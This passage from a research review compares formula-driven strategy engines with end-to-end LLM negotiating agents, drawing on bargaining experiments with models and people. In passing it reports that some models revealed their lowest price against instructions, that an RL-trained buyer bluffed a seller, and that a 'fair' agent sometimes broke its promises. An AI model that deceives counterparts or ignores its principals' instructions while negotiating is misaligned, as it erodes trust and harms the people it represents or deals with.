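Xia and colleagues report that this raised the buyers' deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. For individual models, the rate started between 14% and 62% and ended between 76% and 90%. The buyers also went from losing money to taking more than the entire surplus, which can happen only if the seller sells below cost, as the GPT-3.5 seller often did. It even accepted most offers in the few sessions where its cost was higher than the buyer's budget and no sensible deal existed. So the formula beat a very weak seller, and the only person who took part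 was one of the researchers, who played the buyer in a preliminary study.

Phi-2, a small model specialised in writing basic Python code, gained the most from the formula. Alone it could hardly complete a negotiation, but with the formula it earned a larger total profit than any of the six chat models that also used it. If the wording had mattered much to this seller, the weakest writer should not have come first. Xia and colleagues did not test the formula with fixed phrases, so we cannot tell from their experiment what the LLM's sentences added.

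Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, apply the same idea to trucking. A freight broker hires a carrier to move a load and wants to pay as little as possible. In their design a formula makes every pricing decision, and the LLM is only a "natural language translation layer". The formula is a concession curve, which sets how quickly the broker moves from its opening offer towards its limit:

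offer = floor + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − floor)

The floor is the lowest rate the broker would propose, the target is the rate it is willing to move towards, and β sets the shape of the curve. Suppose the floor is $1,800, the target is $2,100 and half the rounds have passed.

| Shape value β | Share of the way to the target | Offer at halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.18 | $1,853 |
| 1 | 0.50 | $1,950 |
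| 3 | 0.79 | $2,038 |

A β below 1 means holding firm until the deadline is close, and a β above 1 means conceding early. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published this family of curves in 1998 and left the choice of β to the designer. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between floor and target. If the gap is 1%, β is 3 and the broker concedes fast, because haggling would gain little and could lose the load. In the example the gap is 16.7%, so β is 0.18, and the broker would offer only $1,806 at the halfway point.

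The target can also change during the conversation, for example when fuel prices jump. Suppose, with the shape held at 1 for simplicity, that the broker has offered $1,950 in round 5 of 10 when the target drops to $1,980. Recalculating for round 6 gives $1,908, which is less than the offer the carrier already has, and the carrier would probably take that as bad faith. The system instead finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer, which is round 8.33, rounds up to 9, offers $1,962 and continues from there. If the target had fallen below $1,950, the broker would have repeated $1,950. The broker therefore never withdraws an offer, but only 30% of the negotiations in which it had to repeat itself this way ended in a deal.

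Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with GPT-OSS 20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, which chose its own prices. Both negotiated with the same five types of simulated carrier. Savings are measured from 0, when the broker pays its maximum rate, to 1, when it pays its minimum.

| | Formula | LLM broker |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average savings when there was a deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
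| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |
| Deals with "hardliner" carriers | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals with "anchoring" carriers | 24.4% | 60.9% |

The formula saved more on each deal. The LLM made slightly more deals, although that difference could be chance. If a lost load counts as zero saving, the two are nearly level, at 0.444 for the formula and 0.447 for the LLM. A broker who loses a load also loses some goodwill, so the LLM may have done a little better.

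The withdrawn offers are weaker evidence against the LLM than they seem, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left any rule against them out of its prompt. Adding such a rule might have prevented many of them. The formula still has an advantage, because its arithmetic rules out withdrawn offers, whereas a prompt can only make them less likely.

The LLM probably succeeded with stubborn carriers because it could offer more than the formula could. Persuasion had little to do with it, since these carriers were programs that reacted only to numbers. In the simulated loads, the target sits halfway between the minimum and maximum rates, and the formula never goes above the target. Hardliners walk out in round 8 unless the broker's offer has covered 60% of the range. With a minimum of $1,800 and a maximum of $2,400, the target is $2,100 but the broker must offer $2,160, which the formula can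 reach only if the market pushes the target up. The LLM could go as high as $2,400, and its prompt told it to concede more as the deadline approached. A designer could let the formula do the same without a language model.

The study also did not test the translation layer. The five scripted carrier types could not react to the LLM's wording. In another test, GPT-OSS 20B played the carriers and could react to words, but the formula sent its offers in fixed templates. The formula closed 75.8% of those negotiations, and 52.9% of the ones with carriers instructed to be hardliners, so the LLM carriers seem to have been softer than the scripts. None of the 115,125 negotiations involved people or paired the formula with an LLM that worded its offers. The results support setting prices by formula, but they do not show whether an LLM's wording adds value.

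### How language models bargain on their own

The case for separation also depends on how badly language models bargain when they are in charge, and the answer has changed quickly.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, gave four small OpenAI models the house sale that Heddaya and colleagues had used with people. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 benefits both sides. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. People had settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini both settled at $225,000, so the seller gained nothing. The other two models ended at $226,300 and $228,500. Several models, when selling, revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

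Shah and colleagues then changed the bargaining power. In one version, the buyer had several similar houses to choose from. In another, the buyer had new children, an impatient wife and no other leads. These changes should move the price, but GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions. GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 in five of them, including those with the strong buyer and the desperate buyer. The models also used different tactics from people. GPT-4.1 labelled the tactics in the transcripts, and people checked the labels. Careful listening and probing questions made up 30% of human tactics, but less than 5% of each model's.

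Some of this may come from the prompts. In the versions that varied bargaining power, the buyer's instructions gave $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that kept returning to that number was partly following its instructions. Shah and colleagues also concluded that better models do not bargain better, but they tested only four small models, which is limited evidence for that claim.

Newer and larger models make fewer blunders. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how strong demand was and a seller who did not had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the top tier never did. The prompts spelled out the profit formulas, which makes a loss easier to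 spot than it would be in a real purchase. Even so, the most common argument against letting a model set prices, that it will agree to something absurd, now applies mainly to weaker models. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, the buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone, and the agent agreed to $900.

Even when LLMs avoid losses, the split of the gains can depend on which model is used. Liang and Xu found that when two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Better models created more value, but they did not always keep more of it. Alibaba's best model, for example, was the weakest seller against other companies' models. A firm that switches supplier for its chatbot could therefore change its prices without meaning to. If a separate strategy engine decides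 the offers, switching the LLM changes only the wording.

Liang and Xu also varied each agent's patience by stating in the prompt how much value each side lost with every extra round. These settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. Such a prompt is in effect a concession setting written in prose. A designer who uses an end-to-end agent still chooses the strategy, but has to find out by experiment how a given sentence in the prompt changes the price.

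The best models seem to be competitive with trained people. In *PieArena* (2026), which uses cases adapted from business schools, the leading models reached the level of MBA students. Computed strategies can still do better when the rules are clear. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading LLMs and purpose-built programs that calculate offers from probabilities, in the same trading game. The programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The people and the LLMs gained about the same amount.

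Two experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, add some evidence from deals that real people cared about. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about belongings they might sell and then did all the bargaining for them. According to Liang and Xu, the stronger models sold for more and bought for less. In *Project Swap* (2026), each employee chatted with Claude about their reading tastes and sent an agent to trade a book. Anthropic then reran the trading many times and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness was that the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Better conversations with those people might fix that, but a better strategy engine would not. In both experiments, agents bargained only with other agents.

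On December 5, 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which is supposed to show which model does best and why. Newsroom America's report of the announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), does not name the models or the winner.

### Training a model to bargain

The models above were trained to write and follow instructions in general, not to get a good price. Two papers from 2026 train models to do that with reinforcement learning, the method that had ruined the English of the 2017 agents. These papers make the best case for an end-to-end agent.

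In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to play the buyer against an untrained copy of itself, using the Amazon products that Xia and colleagues had collected. Its score for each negotiation was the share of the surplus it won. If the budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and the price is $35, the buyer wins $15 of a possible $20 and scores 0.75. No deal scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1 and ends the negotiation.

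The model first learned to make much lower opening offers. It then pushed so hard for low prices that the seller kept walking away, much as people had walked away from the 2018 agent. Next it raised its opening offers a little, and negotiations began ending in deals again. In the last phase, it lowered its opening offers again and talked for longer, and about 90% of the negotiations still ended in a deal. All three buyers in the table face the same kind of seller over products that were not part of the training.

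| Buyer | Score | Ended in a deal | Share of surplus when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 84% |

After training, Qwen3-30B offered more than its budget in 0.1% of negotiations, down from about 10%. Its advantage over GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time and far more capable in general, also held against sellers it had never practised with. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.408 and GPT-5.4 as buyer scored 0.182, although the trained buyer closed fewer deals (75.0% against 91.4%). Against a seller instructed to insult and threaten, the trained buyer scored 0.499 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.126.

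The second paper, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains a seller that faces three buyers in separate chats and has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. The buyers have different budgets, but all three open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller can't tell from the first bids which buyer is richest. Before training, the seller offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of negotiations. By the end it almost never did, it sold to the richest buyer in about 97% of its deals, and its share of the possible profit on each sale rose from under 10% to 68%. It learned to ask for the full list price, watch how much each buyer raised their bid, and use its remaining messages on the one who raised it most.

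These results weaken part of the 2018 argument. Reinforcement learning no longer has to degrade the language, and a trained model can keep to its budget almost as strictly as a formula does. Training may also be easier than writing rules by hand when an agent must decide whom to talk to as well as what to charge.

It is less clear that the words produce the gains. Liu and colleagues credit the late gains to persuasion, since the buyer opened lower, talked longer and still got its deals. But OG-Narrator, which uses a one-line formula and no training, also did very well against a language model by opening low. The buyer paper mainly compares its agent with other language models, not with a formula-driven buyer, and it does not test whether the seller resists more when the trained agent's prices arrive in plain sentences. The seller in the second paper found the rich buyer mostly by watching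 bids rise, which a program could also do.

These agents practised only on other language models. For an item listed at $70, with a budget of $56, the trained buyer opened at $10 and later wrote "$30? I can go no higher." The seller, an LLM, accepted $30. A person might have stopped answering at $10, and might resent the bluff on finding out about it. He and colleagues found in 2018 that an agent trained on a compliant stand-in drove real people away. Tactics other than pressure can also work between language models. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes in a large MIT competition between AI agents.

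### Arguments that never reach the engine

The strongest objection to separation is that the engine acts only on what the communication layer passes to it. In one of the human negotiations that He and colleagues collected, a seller offers a television for $245 with free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The buyer answers with $225, delivered. Their parser records these as "counter, 245" and "counter, 225". Delivery was one of the two terms under discussion, but the manager has no record of it when choosing a response. The generator still has access to the full text, so the agent may talk about delivery while ignoring it in the bargaining.

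The freight broker has the same weakness by design. Nguyen and colleagues consider it a strength that the strategy engine never processes the carrier's messages, because a carrier cannot manipulate the formula with clever text. But the formula also can't take into account a carrier's legitimate reasons for proposing different terms. A carrier might offer to take the load for $1,900 if pickup moves from Wednesday to Thursday, because it will have an empty truck nearby. That could be the best deal available, but the formula would still return whatever the curve gives for that round. Nguyen and colleagues list pickup times and payment terms among the things they would like to add.

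Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2014 when they built NegoChat to negotiate with people. They found that adding language processing to an existing negotiating agent was not enough. Such agents dealt in complete packages, with every term settled at once, while people in a chat like to settle one issue at a time. If a job applicant wants to agree on the salary before discussing anything else, an agent that can only compare whole contracts has no good answer, even if it understands the request.

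They therefore changed the strategy as well. NegoChat opens with a complete offer to set expectations. If the person turns it down, the agent bargains over partial agreements, starting with the issues people usually consider most urgent. NegoChat-A kept this approach in 2015. It follows a theory that people who cannot weigh everything at once aim for an acceptable result on the most pressing issue, then turn to the next. The antiques agent of Lin, Hale and Gratch settles items piece by piece for much the same reason.

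A designer who keeps the language model separate from the engine that decides the offers has to build the engine around what people will actually raise. Some of that is now practical. The formulas of Konishi and colleagues turn remarks about preferences into probabilities that an engine can use, and an LLM could also report "pickup Thursday" as a new term. Somebody still has to decide what a Thursday pickup is worth to the broker. The engine can't calculate with a term that nobody has assigned a value in advance, while an end-to-end agent can at least guess.

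One compromise is to let the LLM propose the offer and have a program check it. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for the weaker models, and such a check is easy to add to any agent. It would have stopped the $900 iPhone deal. It would not have helped the sellers in the house sale, whose deals would have passed even though they gained nothing by settling for exactly the lowest price they were allowed to accept. An agent therefore also needs a way to seek good deals within its limits.

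When price is the only issue and the limits are known, a formula seems the better way to decide offers. It is predictable, takes little compute, and is about as profitable as the untrained models tested against it. An end-to-end agent makes more sense when people are likely to propose terms that nobody could have listed beforehand and a mistake on one deal is tolerable.

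## Do people reach better deals with agents that converse?

When a person negotiates with an agent, a "better deal" can mean that the two sides agree more often, that the deal creates more surplus, or that the person keeps more of it. It can also mean that the person feels better about the outcome and the process, which researchers call subjective value. An agent can improve one of these and worsen another. If researchers change an agent's wording and strategy at the same time, either could explain a better result.

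### A sales agent with better wording

The experiment that comes closest to testing the communication layer by itself is in *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model* (Vahidov and Carbonneau, 2025). The researchers built a prototype agent that sells phone plans for a company, with a negotiation model as the strategy engine and an LLM that generates the offers as text. People negotiated with the agent, and the researchers compared its results with those of a version without the LLM, so the main difference was the language.

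The selling agent with the LLM reached agreements at better prices for itself, so customers probably paid more. Someone shopping for a phone plan would have little reason to welcome this unless they enjoyed the conversation enough to make up for the higher price.

The company's profit also depends on how many customers agree. Suppose a plan costs the company $20 a month to provide. An agent that sells it to 80 out of 100 customers at $40 makes a profit of $1,600 a month, while one that gets a higher price of $45 but sells to only 60 of them makes $1,500.

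Vahidov and Carbonneau built the agent on the assumption that LLMs show emotional intelligence when they talk to people, and that this improves both the outcome and people's impressions. The price result is consistent with that assumption but has other possible explanations. In the Amsterdam experiment, happy messages produced goodwill but not concessions. An LLM selling phone plans can offer reasons for a price as well as sympathy, and customers may have responded to the reasons.

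The size of any such gain also depends on what the LLM replaces. Almost any sentence might improve on an offer that states only a price, but a well-written template would be harder to improve on.

### Letting both sides write

In the phone-plan experiment, the LLM improved the seller's side of the conversation. A study of supply contracts suggests that free text may also help the person negotiating with the LLM.

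In *Haggling with a Bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who bargained with an LLM supplier over wholesale price and quantity. According to the summary in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people and LLMs in most conditions reached about the same outcomes as pairs of people had in earlier research. The exception was when the retailer carried the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In that case, the LLM suppliers got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

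Inventory risk is the risk of being left with unsold goods. Suppose a retailer orders 100 units at $6 each to sell at $10 each, but sells only 70. If the retailer carries the risk, it pays $600, takes in $700, and makes $100. If the supplier carries it, the retailer pays only for the 70 units it sold and makes $280. A retailer who carries the risk therefore has a good argument for a lower wholesale price.

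Free text lets the retailer make that argument. With only a price and a quantity to send, the retailer can express the worry only as a lower number, which the supplier can't distinguish from ordinary haggling. This would explain why the LLM did better when the retailer had something to explain but no way to do so. Open conversation may also make an LLM supplier concede more, whatever the retailer writes, since several of the models in the previous section conceded easily.

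Which explanation is right matters for agent design. If the retailers did well because the LLM understood their reasons, a strategy engine that ignores the text would take that benefit away, but if the LLM simply conceded too easily, the engine would only be correcting a mistake. Chen and Huang's experiment changed both what people could say and what the agent could respond to, so it varied language and strategy together.

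The question matters in practice because companies already use chatbots to negotiate non-critical purchases with suppliers, according to *Brave new procurement deals*. Many small suppliers who deal with these chatbots will have costs and risks that don't fit into a form.

### Who gets the larger share

*Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) is an early study in which 11 people played Lewis and colleagues' game of books, hats and balls with an LLM agent. Each person played three rounds against each of three versions of the agent, with at most six offers per round. The simplest version had only seen a few examples of play. The second also reasoned through possible deals before making an offer. Only the full version also kept an explicit opponent model, an estimate of what the person valued.

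The simplest agent earned 4.8 points on average, the one that reasoned earned 6.7, and the full version earned 7.6. People earned about as much against the full version (6.30 points) as they otherwise did (6.21). They also rated it more human-like, more reasonable, more willing to compromise and less aggressive.

So the agent's gains didn't come at people's expense, as one would hope from an opponent model in a game where the two sides value items differently. But with 11 people, there were only about 33 negotiations per version. The researchers changed how the agent reasoned, not its instructions for how to talk, so the study is mainly about strategy. Because the same model handled both, though, its wording may have changed too.

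*PieArena* is much larger and uses better-prepared people. Students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school bargained in writing with GPT-5 for up to six rounds of messages. In the first study, Main Street, the students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. In the second, Hire Talent, they negotiated several terms of a job, having received coaching on trading one term for another just before the task.

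Some of the Main Street agents and all the Hire Talent agents had a planning aid. One part tracked what the student seemed to want, and another set a goal and tactics for each round. In the table, each side's share is its part of the surplus.

| | Main Street | Hire Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Price only | Several |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Sessions | 89 | 55 |
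| Ended in a deal | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sessions used to compare shares | 68 | 40 |
| Students' average share | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's average share | 60.3% | 46.2% |

The deal rates are the least controversial result. They are about as high as the rate between people in the 2018 Craigslist negotiations, and higher than the rate of any agent that He and colleagues tested there. The tasks and participants differed, but LLM agents no longer seem to drive people away. However, the rates don't show whether people would agree less often with an agent that sent the same offers in fixed phrases.

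On Main Street, GPT-5 took significantly more than the students whether or not it had the planning aid. If the zone of possible agreement were $100,000 wide, GPT-5 would get $20,600 more than the student on average. The planning aid raised GPT-5's share a little, but the increase could be due to chance. Since the researchers changed only the planning, this part of the study tests strategy, and GPT-5's existing strategy seems to have been enough to get the larger share.

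The result is hard to interpret as a measure of GPT-5's skill, because GPT-5 was always the buyer and the student pairs in *PieArena* bargained over a different case. The buyer in Main Street may have the stronger position, in which case two students might also have split the gains unevenly. The researchers randomised who spoke first, so speaking order can't account for the gap.

Hire Talent avoids this problem because the students took either role at random. Their average share of 53.8% was slightly above GPT-5's, but with 40 sessions the difference could easily be due to chance. Coached students and GPT-5 seem about evenly matched on this kind of task.

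The two studies can't show whether the coaching closed the gap, because they differ in too many other ways. Main Street was a class exercise about a price, Hire Talent was a take-home assignment about several terms, and no uncoached group did Hire Talent for comparison. People may find it easier to do as well as the agent when there are several things to trade.

These students had also taken a whole course in negotiation, and they had course credit, personal feedback and a cash lottery as incentives to take part. A customer haggling for the first time in years would probably do worse than 39.7%. The results therefore give some reason for concern about how gains are divided in simple price negotiations, where a company can most easily use such an agent.

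### Whether there is more to share

An agent could take a larger share and still leave a person better off if it helped them find a deal worth more in total. Two comparisons of people and models suggest this is possible, but in both, the people bargained only with other people.

In one part of *PieArena*, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several terms and reached, on average, 87.4% of the largest surplus the case allowed. Pairs of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, while pairs of GPT-4.1, an older model, reached 80.5%. Pairs of the best models are thus better at finding trades than pairs of trained students. Whether that carries over to a person negotiating with an agent depends partly on how freely the person tells the agent what they want.

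*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* used a simpler game, in which players gain by trading chips they value differently. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can sell the second a blue chip for a green one. The seller gains $0.30 and the buyer gains $0.40, for a combined gain of $0.70.

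Three players take turns proposing a swap, nine times in all, and the other two accept or decline without talking. The researchers recruited 216 people online and paid each of them $4 plus whatever their chips had gained in value. They then gave the same starting positions to LLMs and to a program built for the game.

That program is a good example of a strategy engine. It keeps a probability for every value that the other players might put on each colour, and proposes the swap with the best combination of its own gain and the chance that someone accepts. It then updates those probabilities based on the answer. If it offers a green chip for a blue one and a player declines, it rules out every value below $0.50 for blue chips for that player.

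Players in groups made up only of these programs reached 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people reached 59% and GPT-4o reached 62%. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave a lot to the other side, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People made proposals that looked fairer, but other people rejected them more often.

The study compares whole strategies, and players could not send messages, so it provides no evidence about the effects of wording. It also doesn't show that people would earn more by trading with the program. People might refuse its aggressive proposals more often than other copies of it did. They might do fairly well against a model as generous as GPT-4o, though GPT-5's results on Main Street suggest that newer models are less generous.

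### Preferring one agent and earning more with another

Some of the same researchers later gave people an LLM that worked for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the chip game in groups of three. Each person played three games with a different kind of help in each, and on every turn could use the help or make their own move.

| Kind of help | What the LLM does | Who decides |
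|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggests a move before the person acts | The person |
| Coach | Comments on a move that the person has drafted | The person |
| Delegate | Makes the move itself | The LLM |

All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra instructions. Of the participants, 44% liked the advisor best and only 19% liked the delegate best. But the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate.

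Zhu and colleagues attributed this to how people used the suggestions. In all three games, the LLM's proposals created more joint gain than people's own. With the advisor and the coach, people often changed or ignored the proposals and went back to the more cautious trades people usually make. The delegate did better because nobody edited its moves.

When someone used a delegate, the players without one earned 21.6% more because the delegate made them better offers, so the gains from delegation didn't come from exploiting them. The evidence that the people who delegated also gained is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive.

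The study varied how much control people had and held constant the model's ability and the way players communicated with each other. It is still relevant to a communication layer because it shows that a good offer can lose its value when it has to pass through a person. A strategy engine that only advises a human negotiator would face the same problem, however well the LLM words the advice. A company that chose between these designs by asking users which they liked would also pick the one that earned those users less.

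Keeping control, as some people wanted to, can be sensible when the agent doesn't know what things are worth to its user. The LLM in the chip game knew exactly what every chip was worth to its user, but agents outside the laboratory often have to guess, as in Anthropic's book-trading experiment. Zhu and colleagues suggest a middle way, in which the agent acts by itself but the person has a short time to veto each move.

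People don't always dislike delegating. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave each employee's agent $100, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The participants were enthusiastic and said they would pay for a similar service. But they worked for the company that makes the model, and they were mostly selling things they no longer needed, so they had little to lose from a bad deal. They also had no advisor to compare the delegate with.

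### Talking to a neutral agent after the deal

In one recent experiment, an LLM improved both the deals people reached and how they felt about them, without bargaining for anyone. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain by text chat. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. About 93% of the participants reached an agreement.

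In one of the two conditions, the negotiation ended there. In the other, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately about what they wanted. It had read the agreement and the chat, but not the participants' confidential instructions. A second step combined the two interviews into a new proposal, which replaced the original deal if both people accepted it. Otherwise, the original deal stood. The economist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

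The timing gives people a reason to be open. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch should hide this before the price is fixed, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards the seller can't use it to change the price, and may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang that shows the same pattern. Suppliers who had already won the contract recommended the buyer's preferred project location 94% of the time, compared with 42% for bidders who had to decide before the auction.

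People adopted the LLM's proposal 87% of the time. People in the LLM condition rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 1.11. They also saw the agreement as fairer, were happier with the process, and thought the other side was more satisfied. The proposals rarely changed the price. They improved the deals by adding other terms, which people had almost never put into their own agreements.

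Older software for the same purpose did much worse. In a 1997 study by Rangaswamy and Shell, three of the 14 pairs that reached the improvement stage with an inefficient deal improved it. In a 2016 study of a web-based system called Inspire, 21 of 163 such pairs (13%) did. Both systems calculated new deals from preferences that people entered as numbers before they negotiated. Some users said that their preferences had changed by the end, and Inspire did not let them enter new ones. Users also had to reopen the negotiation with the other side, which people found unpleasant.

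An LLM that can interview people in plain language solves the first problem, and this is probably the best case so far for a communication layer that is good at reading what people write. The comparison with the old systems is loose, however, because the experiment changed the language, the strategy and the procedure together. Yang and Nyarko also wrote the new deal for people and let them only accept or refuse it, a procedure that a program with menus could also handle. The condition without the LLM had no second stage. The experiment therefore shows only that the combination works.

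Some features of the study probably made success easier. Participants were told that they were not competing with the other side for the bonus, and that benefits other than money would count towards it. They could also copy their private instructions into the interview, whereas real negotiators often have to work out what they want. A person who accepts a proposal believes it is no worse than the old deal, but may be trusting the LLM rather than checking.

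People's openness also depended on the LLM serving both sides and on the first deal being safe. If a company's sales agent asked the same questions during a negotiation, it could use the answers to raise the price, so a customer would be wise to say less.

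## Does it matter that people know it is a machine, or how it is presented?

People who negotiate by clicking on a menu know they are dealing with software, but people who type a message and get a sensible reply can't be sure. Buyers who write to a seller on Xianyu, for example, expect a private individual to answer, but FishBargain may answer instead. So a designer who adds a communication layer has to decide what to tell people about it and whether to give it a face or a voice. Both decisions can change how people bargain, even if the offers stay the same.

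### When people know that the partner is an AI

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five short games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's choices apart from people's.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 points, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In the trust game, one player can hand over 2 points, which the researchers triple, and the other decides how many of the 6 to give back. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, players do well if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they name the same planet.

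In each game, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the earnings. The partner stated what they would do if the person had decided and what they would do if ChatGPT had.

| | Person decided | ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer people would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Handed over points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
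| Points given back (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

Every difference was unfavorable to ChatGPT, and having used it before did not significantly reduce the effect. Some of the distrust was misplaced, since ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt and made higher offers than people did in the ultimatum game. People had better reason to be wary in the trust game, where ChatGPT gave little back.

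The participants answered for both kinds of partner side by side, which may have encouraged some of them to treat the two differently. They also played each game once, without feedback or communication. The experiment therefore measures how people react to the idea of an AI partner, and an agent that talks well might change that reaction.

Fu and colleagues studied a task closer to a negotiation. In their Osaka laboratory, 78 people, most of them undergraduates, divided 100 points in each of ten rounds with either another person or GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making offers, and each rejection reduced what both could earn. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI. They proposed an even split 27 times out of 130 to a person and 9 times out of 130 to the AI.

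Despite the lower offers, only 1.9% of the rounds against GPT-5.4 ended without agreement, compared with 8.5% of the rounds between people. This was partly because of GPT-5.4's counteroffers. When it turned an offer down, it proposed, on average, that the person take 58 of the 100 points, whereas people who turned down its offers proposed that it take 19.

How people respond to a poor offer from an AI is less clear. In Osaka, they accepted offers below 50 points about equally often from a person (85%) and from the AI (86%). Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people rejected unfavourable offers more often from an AI than from a person. TechRound, a technology news site, describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which 49.2% of people accepted $0.10 from a supposed AI but only 37.5% accepted it from a person. A tiny offer can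 feel insulting from a person, but perhaps not from a machine. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. But when Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let participants choose their opponent, many picked a human even if it cost them money.

In all these studies, an AI partner might also behave differently from a person, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the label. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) avoided this problem by using only human players. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and participants did not know their own label.

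In groups with both labels, players labeled "AI" earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled "human". When a player labeled "human" faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labeled "AI" were left out of somewhat more deals, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from getting less in the deals they joined. The gap did not shrink over the ten rounds.

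This penalty looks larger than the one in Osaka, possibly because each player could deal with someone else instead. A company's agent often faces the same situation, since its customers can go to a competitor.

### Whether it helps that the AI represents someone

Most negotiating agents act for a person or a company, so people who are stingy with the agent are also stingy with whoever it represents. If people realised this, the penalty might disappear.

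The evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues ran a version of their game in which the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted 97.6% of its offers below 50 points, up from 86.0%, but they offered it no more than before. The researchers had told them only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted out of self-interest. Ozkes and colleagues also found that people gave up more when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

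The two larger studies are less encouraging. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI acted independently and others that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap in earnings was £0.160 when the AI was said to act independently and £0.148 when it was said to act for a human, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. In the games of Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT always acted on behalf of a real person, and people still treated it worse. It made no difference when ChatGPT imitated that person's preferences, collected with seven short questions.

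How the agent behaves seems to matter more. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play the prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner. They told participants from the start whether the partner was a machine, and gave the LLM one of three personalities. The selfish one pursued its own interests, the cooperative one tried to help its partner, and the fair one balanced both sides' interests but slightly favored its own.

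People cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the always helpful agent, and almost a full standard deviation less with the selfish one. Participants who played with the helpful agent were divided over whether others would return its kindness or exploit it. The fair agent sometimes broke its promises, which raises a separate problem about honesty, but people still rated it more trustworthy than human partners.

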